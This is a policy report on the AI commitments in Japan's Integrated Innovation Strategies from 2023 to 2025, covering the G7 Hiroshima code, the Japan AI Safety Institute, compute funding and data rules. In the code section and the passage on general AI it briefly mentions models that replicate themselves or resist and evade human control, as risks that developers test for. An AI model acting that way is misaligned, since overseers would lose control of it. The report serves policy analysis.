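# AI commitments in Japan's Integrated Innovation Strategies, 2023–2025

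## What the Integrated Innovation Strategy is and what its three AI sections say

The Integrated Innovation Strategy (統合イノベーション戦略) is the yearly plan in which Japan's Cabinet assigns ministries their tasks in science, technology and innovation. It covers subjects from fusion energy to seabed minerals, and only a few pages of its main text are about AI. Those pages are still the government's main yearly statement on AI for the period between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's first general law on AI, on 28 May 2025. The Cabinet adopted two editions in that period, in June 2023 and June 2024, and a third nine days after parliament passed the Act.

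### How the government makes the strategy

The yearly strategy falls under the Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which the government draws up every five years under a 1995 law (Nagasawa [永澤], 2023, *「統合イノベーション戦略2023」について*). The Cabinet adopted the sixth plan on 26 March 2021, and it covers fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Its aim is "Society 5.0", the government's name for a human-centred society that closely joins cyberspace and the physical world. It also set a target of about 30 trillion yen in public research spending over the five years, or about 120 trillion yen including private money.

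The Cabinet adopted the Basic Plan twenty months before ChatGPT appeared, so a response to generative AI had to come through the yearly strategies. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) outline of the 2025 edition, *統合イノベーション戦略2025（概要）* (2025), each strategy is meant to follow the direction of the Basic Plan and identify the measures that deserve particular weight that year.

Two bodies review the draft before it reaches the Cabinet. One is the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which the Prime Minister chairs and whose members include ministers and outside experts. The experts at its June 2024 meeting included the head of Keio University and advisers to the bank Mizuho and the telecoms company NTT, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７３回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事録* (2024). The other body is a promotion council of ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary.

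The timetable leaves little room for CSTI or the ministers to change much. On 8 June 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida formally asked CSTI, which he also chaired, to examine that year's draft (Kishida (岸田), 2023, *諮問第38号「統合イノベーション戦略2023について」*). The same day nineteen ministers approved the draft by circulating the papers instead of meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *第１６回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2023). The Cabinet adopted it on 9 June, the date on the Cabinet Office's cover page.

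CSTI met on 3 June 2024. The ministers again approved the draft by circulation that day, according to the Cabinet Office's *第１９回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2024), and the Cabinet adopted it on 4 June. The third edition, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略 2025* (2025), is dated 6 June 2025.

The ministries evidently agree on most of the wording before the strategy is adopted. On 1 June 2023, the Japan News report *Japan to promote use of generative AI while addressing risks* (2023) described the AI part of the draft in terms consistent with the adopted text.

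### What a Cabinet decision binds

The strategy gets its force from Article 66 of the constitution, not from being a law. Article 66 makes the Cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet, Japan's parliament. *「閣内不一致」（閣内不統一）に関する国会答弁について*, compiled by the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), collects government lawyers' answers to the Diet on what this means for ministers. In 2001 an official of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau said that ministers may hold private views as politicians but must follow the Cabinet's policy as ministers. In 2007 the head of the bureau said that the constitution calls on all members of the Cabinet to act as one. A minister therefore cannot openly run a ministry against the strategy.

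The strategy also affects funding. CSTI steers the government's science budget towards priority fields such as AI and quantum technology, as Mizusawa (水澤, 2023) explains in *【1 分解説】総合科学技術・イノベーション会議とは？*. A ministry requesting funds for an AI project has a stronger case if it can cite a sentence in the strategy. But the three AI sections contain no sums in yen, and the Diet votes on the budget every year.

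The strategy imposes no duties or penalties on companies, so in 2023 the government undertook only to "urge" developers and service providers to obey existing laws and guidelines. The Cabinet also cannot commit the Diet to passing a bill. In the 2025 edition, the government therefore promised only to submit an early amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information.

### Why AI came forward in 2023

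Japan had AI policies before ChatGPT, including AI Strategy 2022 and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, and the government kept both. The 2023 edition of the strategy, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略 2023* (2023), says in its opening chapter that AI was drawing new attention because ChatGPT had reportedly passed 100 million users faster than any earlier service and people around the world had sensed a coming change in society. Japan's G7 presidency that year was a second reason for attention. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, ministerial talks on generative AI that were to report back by the end of the year.

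In the same month the government set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. The other members included a lawyer, the head of Sony's research company, the president of the internet company Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima, the founder of Cork. On 26 May the council published a "tentative summary of issues" (AI戦略会議, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理*, 2023). The members wrote that the field was so new that neither experts nor officials could claim to be ahead of others. The ministers' council approved the summary and the draft strategy on 8 June.

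The AI section of the 2023 edition is largely a condensed version of the summary. The summary is the source of the "guardrails" image, the division of duties among developers, service providers and users, and the principle that state support for AI development should respect the market as far as possible.

The differences are more informative. The AI Strategy Council had listed seven risks:

- leaks of confidential and personal information
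- easier and more skilful crime
- disinformation
- cyberattacks
- misuse in schools
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The first six reappear in some form in the AI section of the strategy, but unemployment does not. The section also omits three of the experts' proposals. They had suggested that the government consider pressing the main AI developers directly for transparency, and that it look to third-party certification and audits as models when revising its guidelines. They also wanted developers who received state support to carry more responsibility for risk. Officials cut about sixteen pages to two, so some loss was unavoidable. But three of the four omitted points would have placed demands on companies, so lack of space seems unlikely to be the only reason.

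### Three layouts

| Edition | Cabinet decision | Place of AI in the strategy | Headings of the AI section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 June 2023 | One of five "important technologies", after quantum | International discussion and response to risk; optimal use; development capacity; government organisation |
| 2024 | 4 June 2024 | One of three priority measures for the whole strategy | Innovation; safety and security; international cooperation |
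| 2025 | 6 June 2025 | First in the list of important fields | Research and development; facilities and their shared use; use of AI; appropriateness; people and education; surveys and research; international cooperation |

The Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略2023（案）（概要）* (2023), the summary that CSTI received, lists AI as one technology among several, in a single bullet point with quantum technology, fusion energy and innovation in farming and food.

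A year later the government gave AI its own chapter. The outline of the new draft, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略2024の基本的な考え方* (2024), lists three priority measures. Two of them, an integrated strategy for important technologies and closer cooperation with other countries, apply to all fields. The other, titled as strengthening competitiveness and ensuring safety and security, covers only AI.

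The AI chapter, which the Cabinet Office also issued separately as *統合イノベーション戦略 2024 AI パート 抜粋* (2024), has narrower topics within its three pillars. The innovation pillar covers research, use, infrastructure and people. The safety pillar covers voluntary governance and possible new rules, the safety of AI systems, disinformation, and intellectual property.

The 2025 strategy did not include the priority measures of 2024. It again listed AI among the other fields, but now put it first. The AI section's seven headings largely follow the provisions of the new Act. In 2023 the government wrote almost entirely about generative AI. In 2025 it mentioned the spread of AI agents and the possibility of artificial general intelligence, and promised research on safe cooperation between people and AI and on who is responsible when an accident happens.

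The order of the headings changed too. The 2023 edition opened with international discussion and risk. This order came from the tentative summary, where the experts addressed risk first because they thought it was the larger part of the government's job. In 2024, innovation came first and international cooperation last. In 2025, research and development came first, and the heading closest to safety, now called "appropriateness" (適正性), was fourth.

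The content of the strategies does not suggest that this was a retreat from safety. In 2023 the government had no AI safety body to describe. In 2024 it described the work of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which had opened that February, and in 2025 it added developing testing tools and studying AI security to the institute's tasks. The government did change its argument for dealing with risk, and by 2024 it was presenting safety rules as something that innovation requires.

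### How to read a promise

The sentence on schools in the 2023 edition mentions the hope that AI will improve teaching and lighten teachers' work, the worry that pupils will use it for homework and become less creative, and the aim of drawing up a guideline "before summer". A reader who wants to hold the government to this has to ask who must act, by when, and whether anyone could check the result.

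The sentence does not say who would draw up the guideline, an omission Japanese grammar allows. The AI Strategy Council had named the education ministry in the parallel passage of its summary. The deadline is clear enough, and it is easy to check whether a guideline exists. But the government would only "aim" (目指す) to draw it up, so missing the date would not strictly have broken the promise. The ministry issued a provisional guideline on 4 July 2023, after summer had begun but before the school holidays.

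Most sentences are much less specific. In the same edition, the government undertook to "consider necessary responses" on leaks, disinformation, cyberattacks and copyright in the light of international debate. This commitment includes no ministry or date, and officials could fulfil it just by discussing the issues. The verb "consider" (検討する) is common in all three editions.

Dated promises are rare. The three AI sections contain only four dates for future action:

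- a report to the G7 leaders by the end of 2023
- the school guideline before the summer of 2023
- a study group on AI rules, to start work in the summer of 2024
- a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, to begin operating by about 2030

A commitment without a date can still be checked if it names an institution. J-AISI has a host agency, a steering committee and tasks that outsiders can follow, and the same will be true of the chief AI officers that the government promised in 2025 to place in every ministry. Statements of intent have neither a date nor an institution. In every edition the government declared that it would lead the international discussion on AI, and it is hard to think of an event that would show it had broken this promise.

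The promises on schools, skills and the government's own use of AI include all these types. For schools, the 2023 guideline led to a promise of more classroom pilots in 2024, and by 2025 the task was to publicize the finished guideline. On skills, the government promised in 2023 to improve AI literacy education for all ages. In 2024 and 2025 it used nearly the same sentence about teaching materials, adding only "the state" as the subject. The sentence gives no number or date, so readers can't tell from it whether anything improved. Government use has the clearest record. Ministries began in 2023 with trials that used only public information, and on 27 May 2025 a committee of senior officials adopted a guideline for buying and using generative AI across the government.

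## The Hiroshima AI Process and the Japan AI Safety Institute

The 2023 edition contained one promise that Japan could not keep alone, which was to report to the G7 leaders by the end of the year. The Cabinet Office also tied domestic policy to the talks by having officials consider their responses to AI risks with the timetable of the Hiroshima AI Process in mind. Stalled talks would therefore probably have slowed domestic work too.

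The G7 met the deadline two months early. On 30 October 2023 the leaders issued a statement welcoming eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a code of conduct that turns each principle into more detailed actions. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers agreed on a "comprehensive policy framework", which the leaders endorsed five days later. It combined the principles and the code with an OECD report on generative AI and a plan for joint projects. The ministers also extended the principles to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use. In slides from early 2024, Japan's Cabinet Office credited the agreement to the communications and foreign ministries.

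### What the code means for a developer

The code covers the most advanced AI systems, including generative AI and foundation models (large models on which other companies build products). It sets no threshold for size or computing power, so developers have to judge whether it applies to them.

The first action in the Hiroshima Process code of conduct is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks before a system's release and throughout its life. Developers should combine their own tests with tests by independent testers. One recommended method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The risks to test for include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should then fix the problems the tests reveal and keep a record of them.

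Under the third action, developers should publish a report with every significant new release, covering the system's capabilities, its limits, the uses for which it is unsuitable and the results of safety tests. Under the seventh, they should help people recognise AI-generated content, for example by adding watermarks, "where technically feasible". That qualification leaves developers considerable discretion. In the 2024 and 2025 strategies, the Japanese government promised to support technology for identifying such content, which would make it harder for developers to claim that labelling it is not feasible.

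Other actions are even less specific. Developers should prioritize safety research and AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease, but it is hard to say when a company has done enough.

### Taking the code beyond the G7

In the 2024 strategy, the government committed to using the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to reach countries outside the G7 and to get more organisations to apply the existing principles and code of conduct. Prime Minister Kishida had launched the group in Paris on 2 May 2024, a month before the Cabinet adopted the strategy. It began with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members, and has since grown to more than 50. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries that support the process (AISI, 2026). Members do not have to write the code into their own law.

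The government also promised to support practical projects through a Tokyo centre for experts of the Global Partnership on AI, an international AI policy body. The centre opened in July 2024. The Cabinet Office cited testing technology to counter disinformation as an example of the centre's work.

In 2025 the promises became more commercial. The government wanted AI companies to help with the Friends Group, which had met in Tokyo that February, according to AISI (2025). It also planned closer ties with developing countries, partly to help Japan's own AI industry expand. It would "promote" the use of the code, but it didn't say by how many companies or by when. The aims had hardly changed by the following year. The Cabinet Office's draft *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 19 June, again proposed active use of the Friends Group, this time with an emphasis on South-East Asia.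 It also added a commitment that outsiders can check, to hold an AI summit in Japan "at an early date".

### The OECD reporting framework

The main tool for spreading the code among companies is a questionnaire, which the OECD put into operation in early 2025. It has seven parts:

- how the developer identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and protects its systems
- what it publishes about its systems
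- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- what it does for wider human interests

A company answers in its own words and sends the form to the OECD, which publishes it online. The company can update its answers each year. The OECD does not grade the answers or inspect the company.

J-AISI counted 19 participating companies as of 26 May 2025 and was still using that figure in its July 2026 overview. The old figure is weak evidence for the wider use that the government promised in 2025, though it doesn't prove that participation has stalled.

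The case against the arrangement is that a company loses nothing by staying out, and one that takes part assesses itself. A developer can describe a thorough red-teaming programme without revealing whether the testers found anything serious or whether their findings delayed a release. The companies most likely to report already publish safety documents, while careless ones can stay silent. The G7 did not build audits into the reporting framework, just as Japanese officials had left the AI Strategy Council's suggestion of audits out of the 2023 edition.

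The main argument for a voluntary G7 text is that it brings in companies from different countries. A binding text was unlikely in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating a binding AI law while the United States and Japan relied on voluntary commitments. Under the voluntary text, American companies such as OpenAI and Google answer the same public questions as Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. Customers can compare the answers, and officials can later hold a company to what it wrote. The Japanese government also argued in the 2024 edition, when discussing its domestic guidelines, that voluntary measures can keep up with a fast-changing technology.

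These arguments support publishing the answers, but someone still has to check whether the answers are true. In Japan, this is most likely to happen through technical standards. In the 2025 edition, the government promised to contribute to international AI standards, including standards for certification. By then, J-AISI had begun to prepare for "joint certification", a proposed scheme that would assess an organisation and its AI product together, according to its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025). The scheme was only a topic for study.

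### The founding of J-AISI

The AI section of the 2023 edition does not mention a safety institute. The Japanese government took up the idea later that year, around the time of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November, when the British and American governments were setting up their own institutes. On 21 December, Kishida told the AI Strategy Council that Japan also needed a body to research ways of evaluating AI safety and help write standards, in cooperation with institutes abroad. J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024.

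The director of the Japan AI Safety Institute is Akiko Murakami, a former AI researcher at IBM Japan. She was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan when she took the post, and she has remained an executive in the Sompo group.

J-AISI started with limited duties but a broad scope, as a Cabinet Office comparison of the American, British and Japanese institutes shows. The American institute was to prepare guidelines and tools for tests before release, and developers covered by a presidential order had to report their results. The British institute was to test models itself. The Japanese institute was to study standards and evaluation methods and work with its foreign counterparts. The Cabinet Office provisionally decided not to limit J-AISI to generative AI or large general-purpose models, whereas the British institute concentrated on AI that people could use for military purposes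 or cyberattacks.

### Who directs the institute

The 2024 edition named J-AISI as Japan's central body for AI safety and set out its chain of command. Ministries agree on policy in a liaison meeting, with the Cabinet Office as secretariat, and pass it to J-AISI's steering committee. Murakami chairs the committee, which includes section chiefs from the ministries and representatives of research institutes. The committee reports its plans and results back to the ministries. The Cabinet Office expected the liaison meeting to take place two or three times a year and the committee to meet monthly.

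J-AISI's secretariat, which handles its daily work, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The secretariat has five teams, for strategy, technology, frameworks, standards and security. Ten ministries and agencies took part in J-AISI at the start. By April 2025 the health, agriculture and transport ministries had joined, and J-AISI put the total at twelve because it now counted two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as one. Five public bodies also belong: the IPA and four research organisations, including RIKEN, which runs the Fugaku supercomputer. The five signed a partnership agreement in August 2024 that covers joint research, advice and information sharing.

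This design let the government open an institute quickly from parts it already had, and it gave J-AISI a direct link to policy. In their first annual report, however, the staff called J-AISI a "virtual organisation" whose members work under different rules for handling information, and wrote that the layers of governance made it difficult to respond quickly and flexibly. This is a weakness for a body whose subject, according to the same report, changes by the month or the quarter.

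### Guides first, then a testing tool

J-AISI mostly produced guidance in its first year. On 18 September 2024 it published a voluntary guide to evaluating AI safety for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The guide explains which risks to consider, who should carry out an evaluation and when, and what methods exist. A week later J-AISI published a voluntary guide to red-teaming, which covers assembling a team, planning and carrying out an attack, and drawing up improvements.

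J-AISI also compared Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the government's voluntary guidance, with the AI risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. It published a comparison of the two documents' terms in April 2024 and one of their concepts in September. Companies that work in both countries can use these to see where following one document also satisfies the other. NIST had already compared its framework with other countries' guidelines and with international standards, so the framework also links the Japanese guidelines to those documents.

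In November 2024 J-AISI joined a red-teaming exercise in Singapore on how language models behave in different languages and cultures, together with the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto and other Japanese partners. The same month ten governments held the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco, where Japan and Singapore jointly chaired the session on multilingual testing. Multilingual testing is a sensible speciality for a small institute in a country whose language gets less attention from American developers. The annual report lists 60 talks and panels in Japan but no pre-release evaluation of a commercial model by J-AISI.

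One task that the government added in the 2025 edition, developing testing tools, has a clear result. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, J-AISI released an evaluation tool and datasets as open-source software, according to its slides on that year's work. Companies can use them to run the evaluations described in its guides. J-AISI also updated its evaluation guide with material on multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. It added detailed procedures to its red-teaming guide after trying them on a prototype system, and set up a task force with companies to decide how the evaluation tool should develop.

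The 2025 edition mostly confirmed security work already under way. On 26 March 2025, ten weeks before the Cabinet adopted the strategy, J-AISI had published an overview of attacks on AI systems.

### General AI in the 2025 edition

Of the three editions, only the 2025 one mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its AI section. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the Cabinet Office did not define the term or predict a date. It responded to AGI and to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, by calling for research. The subjects included safe cooperation, responsibility for accidents, and ways to govern a fast-changing technology, such as short cycles of planning, checking and revision.

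The results were to inform governance through the AI Promotion Act, other laws and guidelines. The sentence gives no ministry, budget or deadline for the research, so this is among the hardest safety promises in that edition to check.

It is also a cautious reading of what general AI might involve. The work on responsibility and governance would be just as useful for a factory robot or a medical program. Research on safe cooperation could cover systems that resist or evade human control, but the government did not mention that danger. The G7 code, which Japan helped negotiate in 2023, was more explicit and included models that replicate themselves among the risks developers should watch for.

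A year later, the question of who is responsible when AI causes damage was still open. The Cabinet Office draft of June 2026 called for ministries to "continuously examine" it, now with more capable agents in mind.

### Small staff, no power to compel

J-AISI had about 30 staff in January 2025, including part-timers. The annual report compared this with about 60 at the American institute, 60 at the European Union's AI Office and 100 at the British institute. Hiring was hard because AI specialists were scarce everywhere and public-service pay limited what J-AISI could offer. It relied partly on staff on loan from companies.

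The gap then widened. Later Cabinet Office slides listed 31 staff at J-AISI, some of whom also held posts at the IPA or RIKEN, while the British institute had grown to more than 200 by September 2025. J-AISI received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The British institute's initial budget was £100 million, or about 20 billion yen. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because one is a single supplementary budget and the other a starting fund, but that does not explain a roughly fiftyfold difference. The Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI had overwhelmingly less money and fewer people than its British and American counterparts.

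J-AISI's listed duties are to study, advise and cooperate. They give it no right to inspect a model, demand documents from a developer or stop a release, so it needs a company's consent to examine that company's systems. More staff would not give it this legal authority. The British institute also works largely through agreements with companies, but the Cabinet Office noted that the British institute had privileged access to the leading models.

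On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American developer Anthropic. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and to exchange views on trends in AI. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main points does not include access to models before release.

### Plans for a stronger institute in 2026

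By the start of 2026 the government no longer treated J-AISI's size as only a recruitment problem. In January the economy ministry (経済産業省) published *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for spending from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The plan described J-AISI's staff and budget as too weak for it to do its safety and security work properly. It contrasted this with Britain, which was building its own testing tools, and the United States, which was building the capacity to analyse high-risk models from companies.

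The institute's stated purpose also changed. On 22 January 2026, AISI (2026) still listed its roles as supporting the government, acting as a hub for AI safety in Japan and working with research institutes. Four months later, in *AISIの活動紹介*, the director, Murakami (村上, 2026), gave a different list: J-AISI was to help spread trustworthy AI products, strengthen Japanese industry through international standards, and deter AI-related threats to national security by collecting and sharing information early. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Japan kept the word, but its institute's purpose moved somewhat in the same direction as theirs.

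J-AISI now has to both promote the AI industry and warn about its products, and these jobs can conflict. Its staff would probably answer that companies adopt AI faster when they trust it, an argument the government had used to justify safety rules since 2024. That argument works well for guides and standards but is less convincing when a dangerous model comes from a company whose investment Japan wants.

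The June 2026 draft of the AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet plan that the AI Promotion Act requires, contained the most ambitious proposals so far. The government would "fundamentally strengthen" J-AISI, recruit more technical specialists and build facilities for evaluating models. J-AISI would proactively assess high-performance AI for threats to national security, study how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks, and collect reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from abroad. The draft also called for a mechanism to incorporate test results into ministries' rules and guidelines. If the ministries build it, J-AISI's findings could have practical consequences even without powers of its own. But the passage on strengthening the institute sets no target for staff or funding.

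Cooperation abroad has become more technical. J-AISI and its South Korean counterpart held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on red-teaming multimodal systems. Thirty people took part, about as many as J-AISI had on staff at the beginning of 2025.

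## Computing power, data and electricity for AI

The government plans to provide more than 10 trillion yen of public support for chips and AI by the end of fiscal 2030, and is putting far more money into them than into J-AISI. The AI sections of the strategies do not show the scale of this spending. Even the AI chapter of the 2025 edition's annex, where the Cabinet Office lists what each ministry has done and will do next, includes no figure for compute, the processors and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Readers have to look for the figures in budgets and the economy ministry's presentations.

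### How the promise grew

In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office described compute and data as the infrastructure of generative AI, and the government promised to expand both. It did so because it worried that the largest developers might pull further ahead, since the performance of generative AI depends heavily on scale, and that Japan could lose access to the foreign AI products it relied on. The government also promised to respect market principles as far as possible. These aims are hard to reconcile, because Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers was largely a result of the market.

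The phrase about market principles does not appear in the next two editions. In 2024 the government promised to work with companies so that "a wide range of developers" could use computing power, according to the Cabinet Office. The government also promised to start work on a successor to RIKEN's Fugaku supercomputer, but only to consider how to secure enough cheap low-carbon electricity.

The 2025 edition added a date for the new supercomputer, which is to start operating by about 2030. The government also promised to speed up data-centre construction by planning power and telecoms networks together, a policy it calls "watt-bit" cooperation. The Cabinet Office wrote that the government would also speed up the supply of the graphics processors (GPUs) that robot developers need to simulate virtual training spaces.

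The promise to develop a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer is the easiest to follow. RIKEN began development in January 2025, seven months after the Cabinet promised a start. The annex's deadline, "around 2030 at the latest", is worded slightly more firmly than the main text's, and the annex also commits the education ministry to keeping the gap between the two machines short. The promise of access for "a wide range of developers" is much harder to judge, because the government never said how many developers would get access or how much compute they would get.

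### Who gets the money

Akimoto (秋元, 2025), an official in the economy ministry's AI industry office, described the main programmes in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, a presentation to the cloud industry.

| Programme | Recipients | Public money | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud programme of the economic security fund | Operators of data centres in Japan | Drawn from the supplementary budgets for fiscal 2022 and 2023; no sum per company in the presentation | Compute in Japan that many developers can rent |
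| GENIAC | 53 projects to build AI models, plus data projects | Half or two thirds of costs in the later rounds; no total in the presentation | Models made in Japan and shared know-how |
| Chip and AI support to fiscal 2030 | Chip and AI companies | About 6 trillion yen in subsidies and contracts, and at least 4 trillion yen in financial support | Shares where it invests, and liability where it guarantees debts |

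Under the cloud programme, the economy ministry approves an operator's plan to install AI processors and supports the investment. The operator rents the capacity to developers. By the end of March 2025, the approved plans had produced about 9.8 exaflops of compute, and the ministry expected about 60 by the end of March 2028. Akimoto reported recent expansions by Sakura Internet, SoftBank, GMO Internet and Highreso. Sakura Internet's president sat on the AI Strategy Council, so one of the government's advisers led a company with a direct interest in the policy, though this doesn't show any impropriety.

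GENIAC, a programme to build up Japanese AI, began in February 2024 and helps developers who rent computing power. In the first round, the ministry gave small companies and start-ups fixed grants and paid half the costs of large companies. This support covered only computing time on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, presumably because these American providers had the capacity at the time. In the second and third rounds, developers could choose any provider and claim the cost of preparing data, and the ministry paid two thirds of smaller companies' costs.

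The 10 trillion yen framework is far larger, but much of it is for semiconductors. The Diet amended a law on information processing to let the government invest in, and guarantee the debts of, companies that will mass-produce next-generation chips. The government also created a separate budget account for chips and AI, partly financed by bonds.

Japan's planned public support for chips and AI, 10 trillion yen over several years, is large for Japan but would be roughly a quarter of private AI investment in the United States. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office put that investment at $285.9 billion, about 24 times China's. Ten trillion yen is about $69 billion at 145 yen to the dollar, the rate Akimoto used elsewhere in his slides.

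### The ABCI upgrade in numbers

The state also has its own machines, including the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), which belongs to the national research institute AIST. Before ABCI was upgraded, a team building a language model could reserve 40 to 80 nodes, or linked servers, for up to 60 days, according to the education ministry (文部科学省, 2024). One reservation could therefore provide at most 4,800 node-days.

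AIST opened the much larger ABCI 3.0 on 20 January 2025. Its peak speed is usually given as about 0.8 exaflops before the upgrade and 6.2 after it. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. If both figures count operations at the same precision, ABCI became nearly eight times as fast.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number in a calculation. AI training works well at fairly low precision, and chips run much faster that way. A machine's speed in exaflops therefore depends on the precision, and comparing speeds means little if the precision differs. Akimoto did not give the precision used for his figures for the subsidised clouds. If they are comparable with ABCI's 6.2 exaflops, the private operators had about one and a half times ABCI's capacity in March 2025 and should have nearly ten times as much by March 2028.

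According to the annex, AIST will offer ABCI mainly for publicly funded research and development. A start-up without a public grant will usually have to rent from a private operator, so the promise of broad access depends on price as well as capacity. Neither the strategy nor Akimoto's presentation includes a price target.

Private AI systems in Japan are growing quickly. In July 2025 SoftBank finished installing more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and it called the result the world's largest AI system built to Nvidia's DGX SuperPOD design. That category is narrow, so spending plans better show how Japan compares with other countries. The Cabinet Office cited a forecast that data centre construction in Japan would grow from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion yen in 2029, or about $8 billion at the same exchange rate. In the same slides, it noted that Microsoft alone planned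 to invest $50 billion in data centres and related projects in India by the end of 2029.

### Electricity and the ten-year queue

In 2023 the government treated electricity mainly as an environmental problem. Because AI used enormous amounts of power, it planned to look for ways to use renewable energy, including through data centres outside the big cities, and to encourage chips that used less power. By 2025 the more urgent problem was connecting data centres to the grid.

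Akimoto explained that grid connections are slow because power companies extend the grid in response to each customer's application. Some connections take more than ten years, and applicants who delay for their own reasons hold up others who need the power sooner. A data centre that waited ten years would open too late to help meet the ministry's 2028 compute target, and the chips available by then would be several generations newer than those its owner had first planned to buy.

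Watt-bit cooperation is meant to reverse the order. The government would have the grid strengthened in advance at suitable sites and encourage data centres to gather there, with fast optical networks carrying the data to users. Laying fibre to a distant data centre is generally easier than bringing large amounts of new power into a crowded city. To choose the sites, the government was creating "GX strategic regions" ("GX" is its term for the shift to a low-carbon economy), which would combine support with changes to regulation. In November 2025 it was still inviting proposals from local governments and discussing new rules for the queue.

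Land and industrial water are further obstacles. Akimoto also pointed out that a data centre is only a building, and that the government needed to think harder about what people would use it for.

### Data for training

In 2023 the government was concerned that AI systems might perform worse on Japanese subjects because there was relatively little data about Japan, and that this could harm daily life and industry. The government promised to build a mechanism through which companies and universities could use public bodies' data to develop AI, with due regard for copyright. In 2024 and 2025 it added a promise to expand high-quality Japanese-language data and provide it "in an appropriate form".

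Two years after the first promise, the results were mostly preparatory. According to the annex, officials had studied how to convert government documents into a form suitable for AI training and had released some on a trial basis, but were still considering a permanent system. NICT, the national institute for communications research, had begun to supply its language data to one large company, the telecoms operator KDDI, through joint research. The communications ministry planned to extend this to others.

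Court judgments are a more promising source. Japanese courts issue about 200,000 civil judgments a year, and the justice ministry wants to supply them to companies in machine-readable form with the names replaced. Developers of legal AI could then train models on nearly all of them. In June 2025 the plan still required a new law, which the ministry promised "as early as possible".

In a smaller project, the national language institute is to add later texts to its balanced collection of written Japanese, doubling the collection's size by the end of fiscal 2028. The collection now contains about 100 million words from 1986 to 2005, so it has no texts from the smartphone era. Even after it doubles, it will be far too small to train a large language model alone, but it could help developers test or refine one.

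GENIAC pays for data that nobody can collect from the web. SoftBank is gathering recordings from call centres, and the camera company Safie is gathering video from shops and building sites. Other projects cover medical images, robot movements and 3D models of buildings. The ministry wants the people and companies that supply such data to receive a fair share of the profits. If these projects succeed, they may help Japanese developers more than extra compute would, because foreign rivals can't easily copy the data.

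### The personal data amendment

It is harder to decide whether a company may share medical and customer records for AI training without asking the people concerned. In the 2025 edition, the government promised to consider how consent should work for AI development that can be classed as producing statistics. It would also consider fines to enforce the law before submitting its promised amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information.

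The government kept this promise. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), the House of Councillors, the upper house of the Diet, passed the amendment on 10 July 2026, thirteen months after the Cabinet adopted the strategy. The new exception lets businesses collect personal data without consent if they use it only for statistical analysis and AI development, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti*. The law also provides for sanctions on companies that misuse the data of more than 1,000 people.

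The argument for the exception is that a model, like a table of averages, should contain patterns from many people and nothing about any one of them. A hospital's records could then help train a diagnostic system without affecting any particular patient. The comparison is imperfect because AI models, unlike tables of averages over thousands of people, sometimes memorise and repeat parts of their training data.

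The main political objection was to the transfer of the records, an earlier step. The Communist Party voted against the bill, and its newspaper Akahata (しんぶん赤旗) objected in *個人情報侵害に道* (2026) that companies could now pass on sensitive information such as medical histories with real names attached. A leak at that stage would do the same harm regardless of what the model later learned. Yuasa (湯淺, 2026), writing in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, also warned that use without consent increased the risks of privacy violations and crime.

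Much therefore depends on enforcement, which had been weak. Katsuya Uga, a specialist in administrative and information law, said in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the regulator had issued just one emergency order in twenty years because the legal conditions were strict. He welcomed the amendment's lower threshold for orders and saw the bill as an attempt to balance looser and tighter rules. But he considered the new fines limited and regretted that the bill did not allow consumer groups to sue.

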